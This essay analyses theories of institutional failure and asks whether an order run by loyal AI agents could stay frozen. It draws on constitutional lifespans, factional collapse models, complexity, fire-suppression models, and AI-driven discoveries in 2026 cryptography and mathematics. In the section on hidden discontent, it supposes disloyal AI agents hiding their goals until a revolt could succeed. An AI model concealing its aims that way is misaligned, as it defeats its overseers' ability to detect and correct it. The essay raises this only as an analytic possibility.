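Theories of why rigid institutions fail fall roughly into two groups. In some, institutions fail because people inside them pursue their own interests, which loyal AI agents might prevent. In others, a complicated system and a changing world are enough to cause failure, and loyalty would not help much. The Qing dynasty had problems of both kinds. Replacing its corrupt granary officials with honest machines might have ended the corruption, but it could not have made the farmland grow as fast as the population.

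### How long constitutions last

Written constitutions allow a fairly direct test of whether rigidity shortens an institution's life, because most contain an amendment procedure and have known start and end dates. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82. The average constitution lasted 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50.

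Elkins and colleagues counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. The distinction is partly a formality, since South Korea has overhauled its constitution several times by amendment. On average, though, replacements changed far more. The correlation across 92 features of the texts was 0.53 between a new constitution and its predecessor, and 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments.

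The team estimated how much each hurdle in the amendment procedure, such as the size of the majority required, affected the chance of an amendment when everything else was average. They did this instead of simply counting amendments, since turbulent politics alone can lead a country to amend its constitution often. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Spread evenly over the 50 years, the yearly risk of ending was about 0.7% for the flexible constitution and 4% for the rigid one.

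Their explanation centres on ambitious leaders. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and replaced it. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also wanted re-election, but they had their constitutions amended to allow it, so the constitutions survived. A founder who had wanted to freeze the limit on presidential terms would have failed in all four cases, because even the three constitutions that survived did so by giving up that limit.

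Elkins and colleagues consider executives' personal ambition the main threat to constitutions. An AI executive without that ambition would remove the threat, but rules could still go out of date. For example, Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

Courts can sometimes update old rules without an amendment. The US Constitution is very hard to amend but has lasted since 1789, partly because judges have kept reinterpreting it. In the data, an easy amendment procedure and a court with the power of constitutional review were the two strongest protections. MacAskill's proposal to check an AI-run order against a stored original might remove the second. If the stored AI enforced exactly what the founders meant by each rule, nobody could reinterpret the rules for new conditions. If it protected only their broad purposes, it could act as a flexible court,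 but the founders would have frozen much less.

Norway's constitution turned 200 in 2014, and Tom Ginsburg and James Melton attributed its long life mainly to how easy it is to change. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), they found that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years.

*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), a later paper by the same two researchers, found that a country's amendment procedure predicted constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", measured by past rates of amendment. The gap between 70% and 13% may therefore partly reflect political habits that tend to go with easy procedures. Also contrary to the theory, long, detailed constitutions, which should be harder to adapt, lasted slightly longer than short ones. The evidence still favours flexibility, but it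 does not show that rewriting a rigid constitution's amendment clause would make it last decades longer.

### Lobbies and breakaway factions

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that stability gradually makes a country less able to adjust. Small groups organise to win privileges at everyone else's expense. In Econlib's example, steel producers lobby for limits on imports, which raise steel prices for all users. Other industries see this succeed and form their own lobbies. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists among Olson's conclusions that such coalitions accumulate the longer a society stays stable, and that they make decisions more slowly than the individuals and firms in them.

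A lobby can gain from a policy that does far more harm than good. If its members earn 1% of national income, they bear about 1% of any general loss, so they gain from a law that brings them $1 million unless it costs the country more than $100 million. If they earned half the national income, they would lose from the same law once it cost the country more than $2 million.

A dominant institution that owned everything would bear all the losses from its mistakes, so it would have no reason to make this kind of trade. Olson expected that countries where totalitarian rule or foreign occupation had destroyed the old coalitions would grow quickly once they had a free and stable legal order, as West Germany and Japan did after 1945. But he later argued that coalitions also formed inside the Soviet state, where managers colluded against the planners. AI agents would have no salaries to protect, but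 they could still have conflicting aims. If an institution trained one system to maximise harvests and another to conserve water, each might resist a reform that hurt its results. Agents that all served one goal would avoid this, if someone could define the goal well enough to settle such disputes.

Researchers have often tested Olson's theory, and *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman 2007) reviews more than 50 works, both statistical comparisons and case studies of single countries. But the theory is mainly about economic growth. A slow economy would not be a problem for a frozen order that had deliberately given up growth, though taking ten years to agree on a response to a drought might be.

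Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, built a model in which rivalry between factions breaks up a state. Cooperating factions pool their resources, and the state divides the pool according to political power. A larger share brings more power, so inequality grows. A faction that refuses to cooperate keeps its resources, minus a penalty for conflict, and gains political standing.

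In the version with two factions, each has half the total resources. If the penalty for leaving is *w*, the weaker faction does better by staying as long as its share is above ½ − *w*. If *w* is 0.1, it stays until its share falls below 40%. The leading faction then has 60%, more than it has ever had, and the state breaks apart. Lawson and Oak therefore conclude that a state is least stable when its leadership is at the height of its power. With many factions, each one that leaves makes the rest worse off, which can push others below their own limits and start a cascade.

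The researchers varied the model's assumptions in many ways and found that sudden collapses usually remained. They did not test the model statistically against history, and they say they chose their examples selectively. One example is the empire of Alexander the Great, which broke up at its peak in 323 BC. Alexander had just died without an adult heir, which is an obvious alternative explanation. The model includes force only as a loss of resources, so the leading faction cannot crush a rebellion.

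The weaker faction has leverage over the state because it contributes half the pool, which citizens would lack if machines did all the work. The model would fit an AI-run order better if several companies or governments each controlled some of the machines. Lawson and Oak suggest that states can avoid collapse by limiting the leader's power and keeping resources fairly equal. By definition, a dominant institution's power over outsiders cannot be limited in this way, although its members could still divide power among themselves.

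### Hidden discontent and fading commitment

The economist Timur Kuran tried to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. He argued that people who dislike a regime pretend to support it because opposition is dangerous. The danger falls as more people protest, so each person has a threshold, the size of protest at which they would join. Mark Granovetter had used thresholds the same way in 1978 to explain riots.

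Suppose that one of ten citizens will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first citizen protests and nobody follows. Then suppose a rise in food prices makes the second citizen a little angrier, so that one other protester is enough. The second joins the first, the third sees two people protesting and joins them, and soon all ten are protesting. In either case, an observer the day before would have seen one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens.

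This makes sudden revolutions possible without any large shock, and it also makes them very hard to forecast, because the thresholds are private. In *Cliophysics*, Cherif and Barley (2010) used past regime changes in 48 African countries to estimate how the risk of another change varied with a regime's age. They found no general law. The risk rose and then fell in 27 countries, fell and then rose in 11, and moved in one direction in the rest. They described Libya as relatively stable compared with Zimbabwe. Within a year of publication, rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, while Robert Mugabe ruled Zimbabwe until 2017. One bad comparison does not discredit the method, but it is hard to infer from past regime changes what people would do if their neighbours rebelled first.

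A regime with good surveillance might estimate how much open opposition people would need to see before joining a revolt, although repression also makes the information that rulers receive less reliable. Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell in 1989 largely because their own armed forces, or their patrons in Moscow, would not use force to save them. Armed machines that reliably followed orders would end rulers' dependence on people who can refuse.

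Kuran's argument could apply to AI agents instead, since a disloyal agent might also hide its goals until it expected to succeed. If the agents were copies of one another, they would probably share the same threshold for revolt, so there might be no small early mutiny to warn anyone. The definition of a dominant institution requires reliable loyalty, so this possibility does not count against the conclusion that such an institution would be stable, but it does make it harder to know whether one has been built.

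Institutions can also fail without a revolt when the people in them stop trying. Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek (2024), in *How institutions decay*, use a psychological theory that distinguishes three motives: enjoyment, personal gain and doing the right thing. They consider the last motive the weakest because it fades unless people keep seeing others act on it. Nurses or civil servants may therefore put in less and less effort while the formal rules stay the same. People also take their colleagues' behaviour as a guide to what is normal, so standards can slip a little at a time. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster of 1986, for example, staff gradually came to accept risks they would once have considered too high.

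AI agents need not get bored or resentful, but if they learned from each other's behaviour, their standards might slip as they did among the *Challenger* staff, who judged each launch partly by the ones before it. An AI-run order could help prevent this if it kept comparing its agents with MacAskill's stored original, a fixed copy.

### Added complexity and rot

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies become more complex by solving problems. A society might respond to famine by building granaries, for example, then appoint inspectors to prevent theft. In *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (1995), he identifies diminishing returns to problem solving as a primary cause of collapse. Societies solve the easy problems first, so later solutions require more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much on upkeep that it has little left for the next emergency.

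Suppose that *n* layers of administration bring a total benefit of 10√*n* and that each layer costs 1. The first layer adds 10 and the second about 4. The twenty-sixth adds slightly less than its cost. An institution that keeps adding layers because each one addresses a real complaint has no surplus left when it reaches 100.

Cheaper administration postpones the point at which new layers stop being worth their cost. If the total benefit of *n* layers grew with the square root of *n*, and only the first 25 were worth having, then halving the cost of each layer with AI would make the first 100 worth having. An order that added one layer every ten years would reach that limit after 1,000 years instead of 250. To keep adding useful layers at that rate for a million years, it would need to cut the original cost by a factor of about 63, which does not sound impossible. But if the benefit grew with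 the logarithm of *n*, costs would have to fall roughly ten-thousandfold from the level at which ten layers were worth having. Nobody has measured how the benefit grows with the number of layers in a state.

In a talk at the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2003), Tainter described three long-run outcomes: collapse, recovery through simplification, and growing complexity sustained by using more energy. His usual examples are, respectively, the western Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire after it lost much of its territory in the seventh century, and modern industrial countries. The Niskanen Center's *The Possible Relevance of Joseph Tainter* notes that premodern states could get new wealth mostly by conquest, so his model may fit the modern world less well. A new source of energy can also restart the process.

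Tainter thinks the pattern still holds for research. Utah State University reports that he and his colleagues examined three million patents and found that research teams had grown greatly since the mid-1970s while patents per inventor had fallen. This is suggestive, but patents are a crude measure of research output. Inventions may have become more valuable as well as harder to make, and larger teams automatically mean fewer patents per person.

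Loyal agents would not stop complexity from accumulating, because every new layer might be a sensible and honest response to a problem. They might be better at removing old layers, since no official would lose a job. But they would still have to work out which rules no longer did anything, which is hard because a flood rule may look useless for 200 years and then save a city.

Robin Hanson describes a similar process as rot in Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, starting with software. As programmers change a system to add features or suit new hardware, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Each change makes the next one more expensive, until it is cheaper to replace the system. Legal codes also grow more tangled, although rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Rot does not always end in death, since older firms grow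 more slowly than young ones but do not seem to face a higher risk of dying.

Hanson contrasts these with whole industries and ecosystems, which often improve over long periods because new members replace old ones. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. He asks whether it would behave more like an industry or an old program, but does not claim to know.

A frozen institution might decay without collapsing. In *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that global structures which suppress internal dissent may last a very long time while they rot. He sees this as the danger, but founders who cared only about keeping a rule in force might find the decay acceptable.

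An AI-run order would itself be made of software, so the comparison applies literally. Software rots mainly because people keep changing it to suit new needs. An unaltered program keeps giving the same outputs from the same inputs for as long as working hardware exists. The completely stagnant order that Finnveden and colleagues describe could therefore avoid most rot, while one that kept adapting its policies could not. Capable AI could rewrite the adaptable parts from scratch whenever they became too tangled, but not the frozen core. Every new version of the adaptable parts would have to remain compatible with a core written for conditions that no longer existed.

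### Small disturbances and large ones

Holling and the ecologist Lance Gunderson described an "adaptive cycle" of four phases that many ecosystems seem to go through. After a fire, fast-growing plants spread over open ground. As the forest matures, a few dominant species take up most of the space and nutrients. Then a fire or an insect outbreak releases these resources, and new combinations of species can establish themselves. Gunderson and Holling applied the cycle to societies too.

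An institution is in a rigidity trap when it is stuck in the mature phase of the adaptive cycle, with plenty of resources and tightly connected parts but no ability to try anything new. A frozen order would be a deliberate attempt to stay in this phase. The idea is hard to test because the cycle has no fixed length and one can fit almost any history to it. Gunderson and Holling themselves worried about people trying to fit everything into it. Human institutions in this phase lose unusual skills as the people who have them retire. An AI-run order could store such skills, as the Greenland Norse could not, so it might lose less of its ability to change than a human bureaucracy would, provided it was willing to use them.

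In 1996, Holling and the conservation biologist Gary Meffe described how attempts to control nature tend to go wrong. When firefighters put out every small fire, dead wood accumulates. The policy looks successful, and people build houses among the trees. The fire service concentrates on putting fires out more efficiently and pays less attention to the forest. Fires are also easiest to put out in mild weather, so those that escape tend to start in hot, dry winds.

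Suppose a forest gains one unit of fuel a year, each fire burns all of it, and the damage equals the square of the fuel. If there is a fire every five years, each does 25 units of damage, for a total of 250 over fifty years. If firefighters prevent all fires until the fiftieth year, that one fire does 2,500. But if the damage were proportional to the fuel, the total would be 50 in both cases. Suppression makes things worse only if fuel builds up and damage rises faster than the fuel does. If dead wood rotted quickly, as pressure fades in some rigid institutions, suppression might work indefinitely.

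Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth applied this argument to Egypt four years before Taleb's essay on Syria, when protests had just ended Hosni Mubarak's thirty-year rule. Egypt fits the argument, but they wrote after the event, and Mubarak fell only when the army stopped supporting him. When soldiers are human, a protest that has done almost no damage can end the regime once the army changes sides. If obedient machines replaced the soldiers, the damage might hardly rise at all, and the second condition for harmful suppression would not be met.

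That defence works for protest but not for pests, disease or power grid faults, where small failures can build into large ones however loyal people are. For these, an AI-run order could copy the foresters who now deliberately burn small areas in mild weather, and it could accept minor faults to learn from them, as some operators of digital infrastructure do. Taleb calls a system antifragile if disturbances improve it. The standard example, according to *Temporal, Structural, and Functional Heterogeneities Extend Criticality and Antifragility*, is the immune system, which grows stronger after exposure to pathogens. The immune system improves by changing, so an order with a frozen core could improve only the policies around that core in this way.

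### Protection against the wrong hazard

An institution can also become fragile by preparing too precisely for the dangers it expects. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle studied this with a simple model of a forest, a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each holding a tree or a gap. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. A planner who knows where sparks usually land arranges the gaps as firebreaks so that as many trees as possible survive on average.

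Trees planted at random do badly once the forest is dense, because most of them join into one large cluster. A forest with planned firebreaks can be much denser and still keep more than 90% of its cells as living trees after a spark. The firebreaks are close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. Carlson and Doyle found in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that if sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, they often hit the large unprotected blocks, and that a single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through. They call this combination of strength against expected hazards and extreme weakness against unexpected ones "highly optimized tolerance".

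Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, give a formula for dividing limited protection between hazards. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of hazard *i*, *r*ᵢ the protection against it, and *R* the total protection available. If the loss from a hazard is 1/*r*ᵢ, the expected loss is the sum of *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ. At the best split, moving a little protection from one hazard to another must make no difference, so *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ² has to be the same for all of them. Protection should therefore be proportional to the square root of probability:

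*r*ᵢ = *R*·√*p*ᵢ / (√*p*₁ + √*p*₂ + …)

Suppose that 99 disasters in 100 are floods and one is an epidemic, and that an order has eleven units of protection. The best split is in proportion to the square roots of 0.99 and 0.01, which are about 0.995 and 0.1, so it is about 10 to 1. The expected loss per disaster is 0.99/10 + 0.01/1, or about 0.11. If the frequencies of floods and epidemics then reverse, the loss rises to 0.01/10 + 0.99/1, or about 0.99. An even split gives a loss of about 0.18 in both cases.

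| Protection against floods and epidemics | Expected loss if floods stay common | Expected loss if epidemics become common |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 8.4 and 2.6 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 5.5 and 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The even split has a lower average loss than the specialised one only if the chance of a swap is above about 8%. At that chance, the compromise in the middle row is better than either, with an average loss of 0.14 instead of 0.18. A planner unsure of its forecasts can therefore gain a good deal of safety by giving up a little peak performance, which Carlson and Doyle mention engineers do routinely. The fragility comes from optimising for a forecast with too much confidence, and a well-designed AI might avoid this.

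This kind of caution, like a simulated crisis, covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. There would be no protection against a third hazard, and in this formula the loss from it would have no upper limit. Real losses can't exceed what there is to lose, but a frozen order could lose all of it.

This can happen without selfish officials or rival factions. The planner in the forest model leaves some blocks unprotected because its only goal is to save trees and it pursues that goal perfectly. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found a related trade-off in linear networks, whose parts respond in proportion to their inputs. These networks can be robust to changes in their connections or efficient at tasks such as sending information over long distances, but they cannot be as good as possible at both. Governments are not linear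 networks, so the result does not prove that an efficient AI-run order must be fragile, but it is a reason to think that better engineering alone might not remove the problem.

Competition usually discourages spare capacity, because a firm that keeps half its machines idle in case of trouble loses customers to one that does not. A dominant institution would have no rivals, so it could keep far more in reserve than any past state. This is probably its defenders' best reply to Carlson and Doyle. But if it kept those reserves against the wrong dangers, the institution would have no better-prepared rival to learn from.

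## New technology as a source of change, and whether it could end

A state can keep reserves against floods and epidemics because it has dealt with both before, but it has no way to stockpile against an invention that nobody has made yet.

Inventions change institutions by altering who can fight, produce, communicate or organise. Siege cannon let fifteenth-century kings knock down the castles that nobles had used to defy them. Railways and telegraphs let governments send troops and orders to distant provinces much faster. An invention can also strengthen an old institution. After Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 made it cheap to clean the kind of cotton that grew inland, slavery spread across the American South. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

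### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, and Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in 1517. Jan Hus had made similar complaints a century earlier, before the press existed, and was burned at the stake. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin tested whether printing helped the Reformation spread by comparing European cities with and without a press by 1500.

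Printers may have chosen cities that were already rich, literate and restless, so simply comparing cities with and without presses could mislead. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz, because printers spread outwards from there and nearby cities tended to get a press earlier for reasons that had little to do with religion. On this estimate, a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. The method works only if distance from Mainz did not affect religion in any other way, which is debatable, since the cities near Mainz also lay in the Holy Roman Empire, where a sympathetic prince or council could shelter reformers. A press was also not enough by itself, since Venice printed more than almost any other city and stayed Catholic.

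In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold found that Protestant ideas spread more in German-speaking cities where several printers competed, and that these cities were more likely to write the Reformation into local law. To separate the effect of competition from that of local demand, they used the deaths of printers, which changed competition more or less by accident. A lone printer had a comfortable business with the authorities to protect, while a printer with competitors had more reason to print whatever sold. If this is right, a press owned by a single loyal institution would have done much less damage to the Church.

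### Why rulers block inventions

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why some rulers reject technologies that would make their countries, and themselves, richer. They attribute this to a "political replacement effect". An invention can weaken the advantages that keep a ruler in office, and a ruler who expects to be replaced does not expect to enjoy the extra wealth.

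In a simplified version of the argument, let *p* be the ruler's chance of staying in power, *R* the value of staying, *g* the extra revenue from an invention, and *d* how much the invention reduces that chance. Adopting the invention is worth (*p* − *d*)(*R* + *g*) to the ruler, and blocking it is worth *pR*. Suppose *p* is 0.9, *R* is 100 and *g* is 10. If the invention cuts the ruler's chance by 0.2, adopting it is worth 77 and blocking it is worth 90, so the ruler blocks it. If it cuts the chance by only 0.02, because the ruler is very secure, adopting it is worth about 97, so the ruler adopts it.

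Foreign rivals make blocking less attractive. If staying backward adds 0.3 to a country's chance of being conquered, blocking is worth only 60, and even the insecure ruler does better by adopting. Strong competition at home has a similar effect, since a ruler who refuses useful inventions will probably lose office anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect blocking mainly from rulers who face little competition but could still lose power.

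Acemoglu and Robinson use Russia as an example. Under Tsar Nicholas I, the finance minister Egor Kankrin opposed railways, and until 1842 the country had a single short line. After Britain and France defeated Russia in the Crimean War, the government built railways in earnest and freed the serfs. This sequence fits their theory well, but they chose it as an illustration, and Russia's poverty and size may also help explain why it had so few railways.

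A dominant institution would be about as secure as a ruler can get, so *d* would be close to zero, and the theory predicts that the institution would welcome inventions. But the model is about rulers who want to stay in office. The founders of a frozen order also want to keep certain rules, and they might block an invention that undermined those rules even if it left them safely in power.

### Ottoman printing and Japanese guns

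According to the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Jews who had fled Spain were printing in Istanbul within a decade of the first supposed ban, but Ibrahim Müteferrika did not get permission to print in Ottoman Turkish until 1727, and then only on non-religious subjects. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin attribute the delay to the sultans' dependence on religious scholars, who vouched for their right to rule and would have lost influence if anyone could print. The sultans adopted gunpowder quickly. Guns did not threaten the scholars, and the empire had dangerous neighbours.

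In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz doubts that the early bans happened. She traces the story to European writers and finds no good Ottoman evidence for it. Demand may also have been low, since the empire had many skilled copyists and readers who valued handwriting. Müteferrika died with much of his stock unsold. The contrast with gunpowder suggests that someone blocked the press, but doesn't prove it.

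Japan is the more famous case. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of them. After the Tokugawa family unified the country around 1600, the government brought the main gunsmiths under its control and production fell. Noel Perrin popularised the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Finnveden and colleagues take it from Jared Diamond, who tells it in much the same way. The story seems to match the theory almost perfectly, because a gun let a peasant kill a samurai, no foreign enemy was near, and the policy ended once American warships arrived in 1853.

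Historians of Japan have found a more complicated history. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes guns as ordinary farm tools that villagers registered and used against boar and deer. In some places villagers had more guns than the samurai. Peace alone would have reduced orders for weapons, even without a deliberate policy of giving them up. Some officials had also started to worry before 1853. News of China's defeat in the First Opium War was already arriving when Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western gunnery near Edo in 1841.

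Japan's shogunate had no wars to fight and let its military technology fall two centuries behind. It survived until better-armed outsiders came, then rearmed but still fell in 1868. This gives some support to the idea that an isolated order can last a long time with old technology, though 250 years is very short compared with a million years.

### Discoveries that need no factory

Guns and printing presses took decades to spread because people had to make them, whereas a mathematical result can have effects as soon as people learn of it. Two results from the autumn of 2026 show both how disruptive such a discovery can be and how limited the disruption can be.

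The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that this is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method takes roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, ignoring constants. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, so no value of *c* works.

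Many theorems had assumed the hypothesis. One was that no method of finding *k* people in a large network who all know each other does much better than checking every possible group. That theorem loses its support, though its conclusion may still be true. The result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the field's central open problem. It also adds nothing new on other famous hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

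It has no practical use so far either. If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent for a puzzle with a million variables is 0.97*n*, hardly better than trying every combination. The exponent would fall to an eighth of *n* only with about 2 to the power of 10,000 variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers engineers already use. Researchers lost a foundation that had stood for 27 years, but no working computer system failed as a result.

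The second result came in November, when Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, weakened RSA with 1,024-bit keys. RSA is used to encrypt and sign messages, and its security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. The agents reduced the computation needed to forge a signature, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. One forgery took the equivalent of 391 years of work by a single processor core, down from 1,380 in an experiment two months earlier, mostly because of better code. The attacker must first get the signing device to sign about 4 billion chosen inputs, and never learns the secret key. The team tested the attack on a software imitation of such a device.

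A separate paper proposed sharing the early stages of the work between many keys. These stages would take about as much work as breaking one key, and each key after that about a thirtieth as much, so breaking thirty keys would take about as much work as breaking two separately. Nobody has run this method yet. Standards bodies had long since stopped approving 1,024-bit keys for new signatures, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks.

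Both results affected things that were either theoretical or obsolete, but other findings may be more harmful. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US government's code-breaking agency, and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. They did not name the affected methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that this lack of information will cause a rushed upgrade, which could cost far more than a planned one and disable important systems.

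It was lucky that replacements existed, since their designers had a different danger in mind. Not all of them are sound. In July, Anthropic's AI model Claude took about 60 hours to find a flaw in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, that experts had missed in two years of examination. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that, for the smallest test version, the number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

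The rate of such surprises seems to be rising. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, although Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) adds that the AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

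MacAskill, who defends the idea that AI could make institutions permanent, writes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that AGI would take society through many new technologies within years or decades, after which the upheavals would stop. An order founded early in that period would face more new inventions per year than any past state, while its own AI systems were still immature. Founders could wait, but somebody else might act first. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which an institution makes itself stable for a few decades and then gradually for longer.

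### Running out of things to invent

Technological maturity, if it ever came, would permanently end the pressure that new technology puts on frozen institutions. This assumes that the number of important technologies is finite. That is plausible for physical devices, because the laws of physics limit how fast a signal can travel, how much energy a kilogram of fuel holds and how efficient an engine can be. Once engineers are close to all such limits, further improvements can't shift much power from one group to another.

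A long gap between discoveries is weak evidence that they have ended. Suppose an order starts by treating every possible yearly chance of a surprise between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* years without one, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* years will also pass without one. After 10,000 such years, the chance of a further million is only about 1%. The exponential time hypothesis had gone only 27 years without a surprise.

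This calculation is unfair to the defenders in one respect, because it assumes a constant yearly chance. If inventions run out, the chance falls over time, and a good physical theory could give better grounds for confidence than a count of quiet years. An order could also benefit from technological maturity without knowing it had reached it. It would only have to keep watching for new inventions, which would be wasteful but not dangerous if nothing was left to find.

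Mathematics is harder to exhaust than engineering because there are always more theorems to prove, but some mathematical questions can be settled permanently. In 1949, Claude Shannon proved that no amount of mathematical skill or computing power can break a message encrypted with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Such keys are inconvenient to distribute, so the internet relies on methods like RSA, which nobody has proved to be hard to break. A dominant institution could manage the distribution and stop relying on unproved mathematics for its most important messages, though this would not protect against faults in the machines that hold the keys.

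### Forbidding research

An order that can't wait for discoveries to run out could try to stop people and machines from making them. To succeed, it would have to detect forbidden research everywhere, for as long as the order lasts.

An early test came in late 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to two Reuters sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. Within two months, the usual difficulties had appeared. Foreign companies could continue their work, and one source estimated that Chinese models were as little as 90 days behind. Researchers complained that the pause stopped them from examining old methods just as those methods had come into doubt. The US government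 had tried and failed to control encryption in the 1990s.

Forbidden discoveries may also be cheap to make. Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis independently of OpenAI. According to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a model produced the core of the refutation with 14 million tokens (the word fragments such models write in) and no human input. Even at $100 per million, those tokens would cost $1,400, excluding the cost of building the model and of any failed attempts. The two companies reached the result within days of each other, so stopping one would not have prevented the discovery, and an effective ban has to cover every machine capable of the work.

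With no foreign rivals, a dominant institution would find surveillance easier than the NSA does, and Finnveden and colleagues think it could cheaply watch anyone able to build a dangerous weapon or a competing power. It could choose to ban only the few kinds of research that threatened it. If it chose complete stagnation, it would also reduce the risk that the values of its AI systems would drift.

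The harder problem is that an order that stops research also gives up its benefits. HAWK was just as weak before Claude found the flaw. If nobody had looked, governments might have adopted it, and the first person to look in secret would have had an advantage over everyone. A ban on studying viruses would make an engineered plague less likely but leave the population without new vaccines against a natural one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an order that stopped research too early might not leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. An order could keep the defences by letting a small, closely watched group of its own machines continue the research, but it would then have to deal with whatever they discovered.

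### Adopting every invention first

The last route accepts that inventions will keep coming and relies on the institution to get each one first. Finnveden and colleagues argue that new technology changes which values win only when the competing groups start out fairly equal. Once one institution is dominant, it is implausible that an invention would favour a weak group's values so strongly that the group could overpower the institution.

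This argument is good on who holds power but weaker on what happens to the society they rule. The Catholic Church was among Gutenberg's first customers, and he printed indulgences for it in the 1450s, more than sixty years before Luther objected to them. Early adoption brought the Church revenue but no control over what other printers did. A defender can correctly answer that the Church had neither a monopoly on presses nor an army of loyal machines, and Dittmar and Seabold's results suggest that a monopoly would have mattered.

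Rulers who control a technology may still be changed by using it. After 1868, Japan's new leaders, most of them samurai, imported Western weapons, railways and factories to defend the country against foreigners. A modern army needed conscripts, so they drafted commoners, and within a decade they had abolished the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords. Britain's landed elite is Acemoglu and Robinson's example of rulers secure enough to let industry grow. They kept office for generations, but by 1911 industrial Britain had voters and parties strong enough to strip the House of Lords of its veto.

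Past rulers depended on soldiers, workers and voters, but a dominant institution would not. The contraceptive pill is a better test of whether new technology could change a frozen order, because it changed the family without threatening the government. US regulators approved it in 1960. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in *The Power of the Pill* (2002) that easier access to it led young women to marry later and to enter professions such as law and medicine in greater numbers. An order whose frozen core was a constitution and a police force could adopt such an invention without changing either. But if the core were a particular form of marriage, the order might lose it within a generation through a product that it had tested, approved and distributed itself.

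The institution could refuse the inventions that endangered its core and adopt the rest. Refusing an invention amounts to banning it, which would need enforcement, and someone would have to predict how each invention would change the way people live. The institution might try an invention in one province first, which would reveal the quick effects, but others could take much longer to appear. The House of Lords, for example, kept its veto for well over a century after the first steam-powered mills opened.

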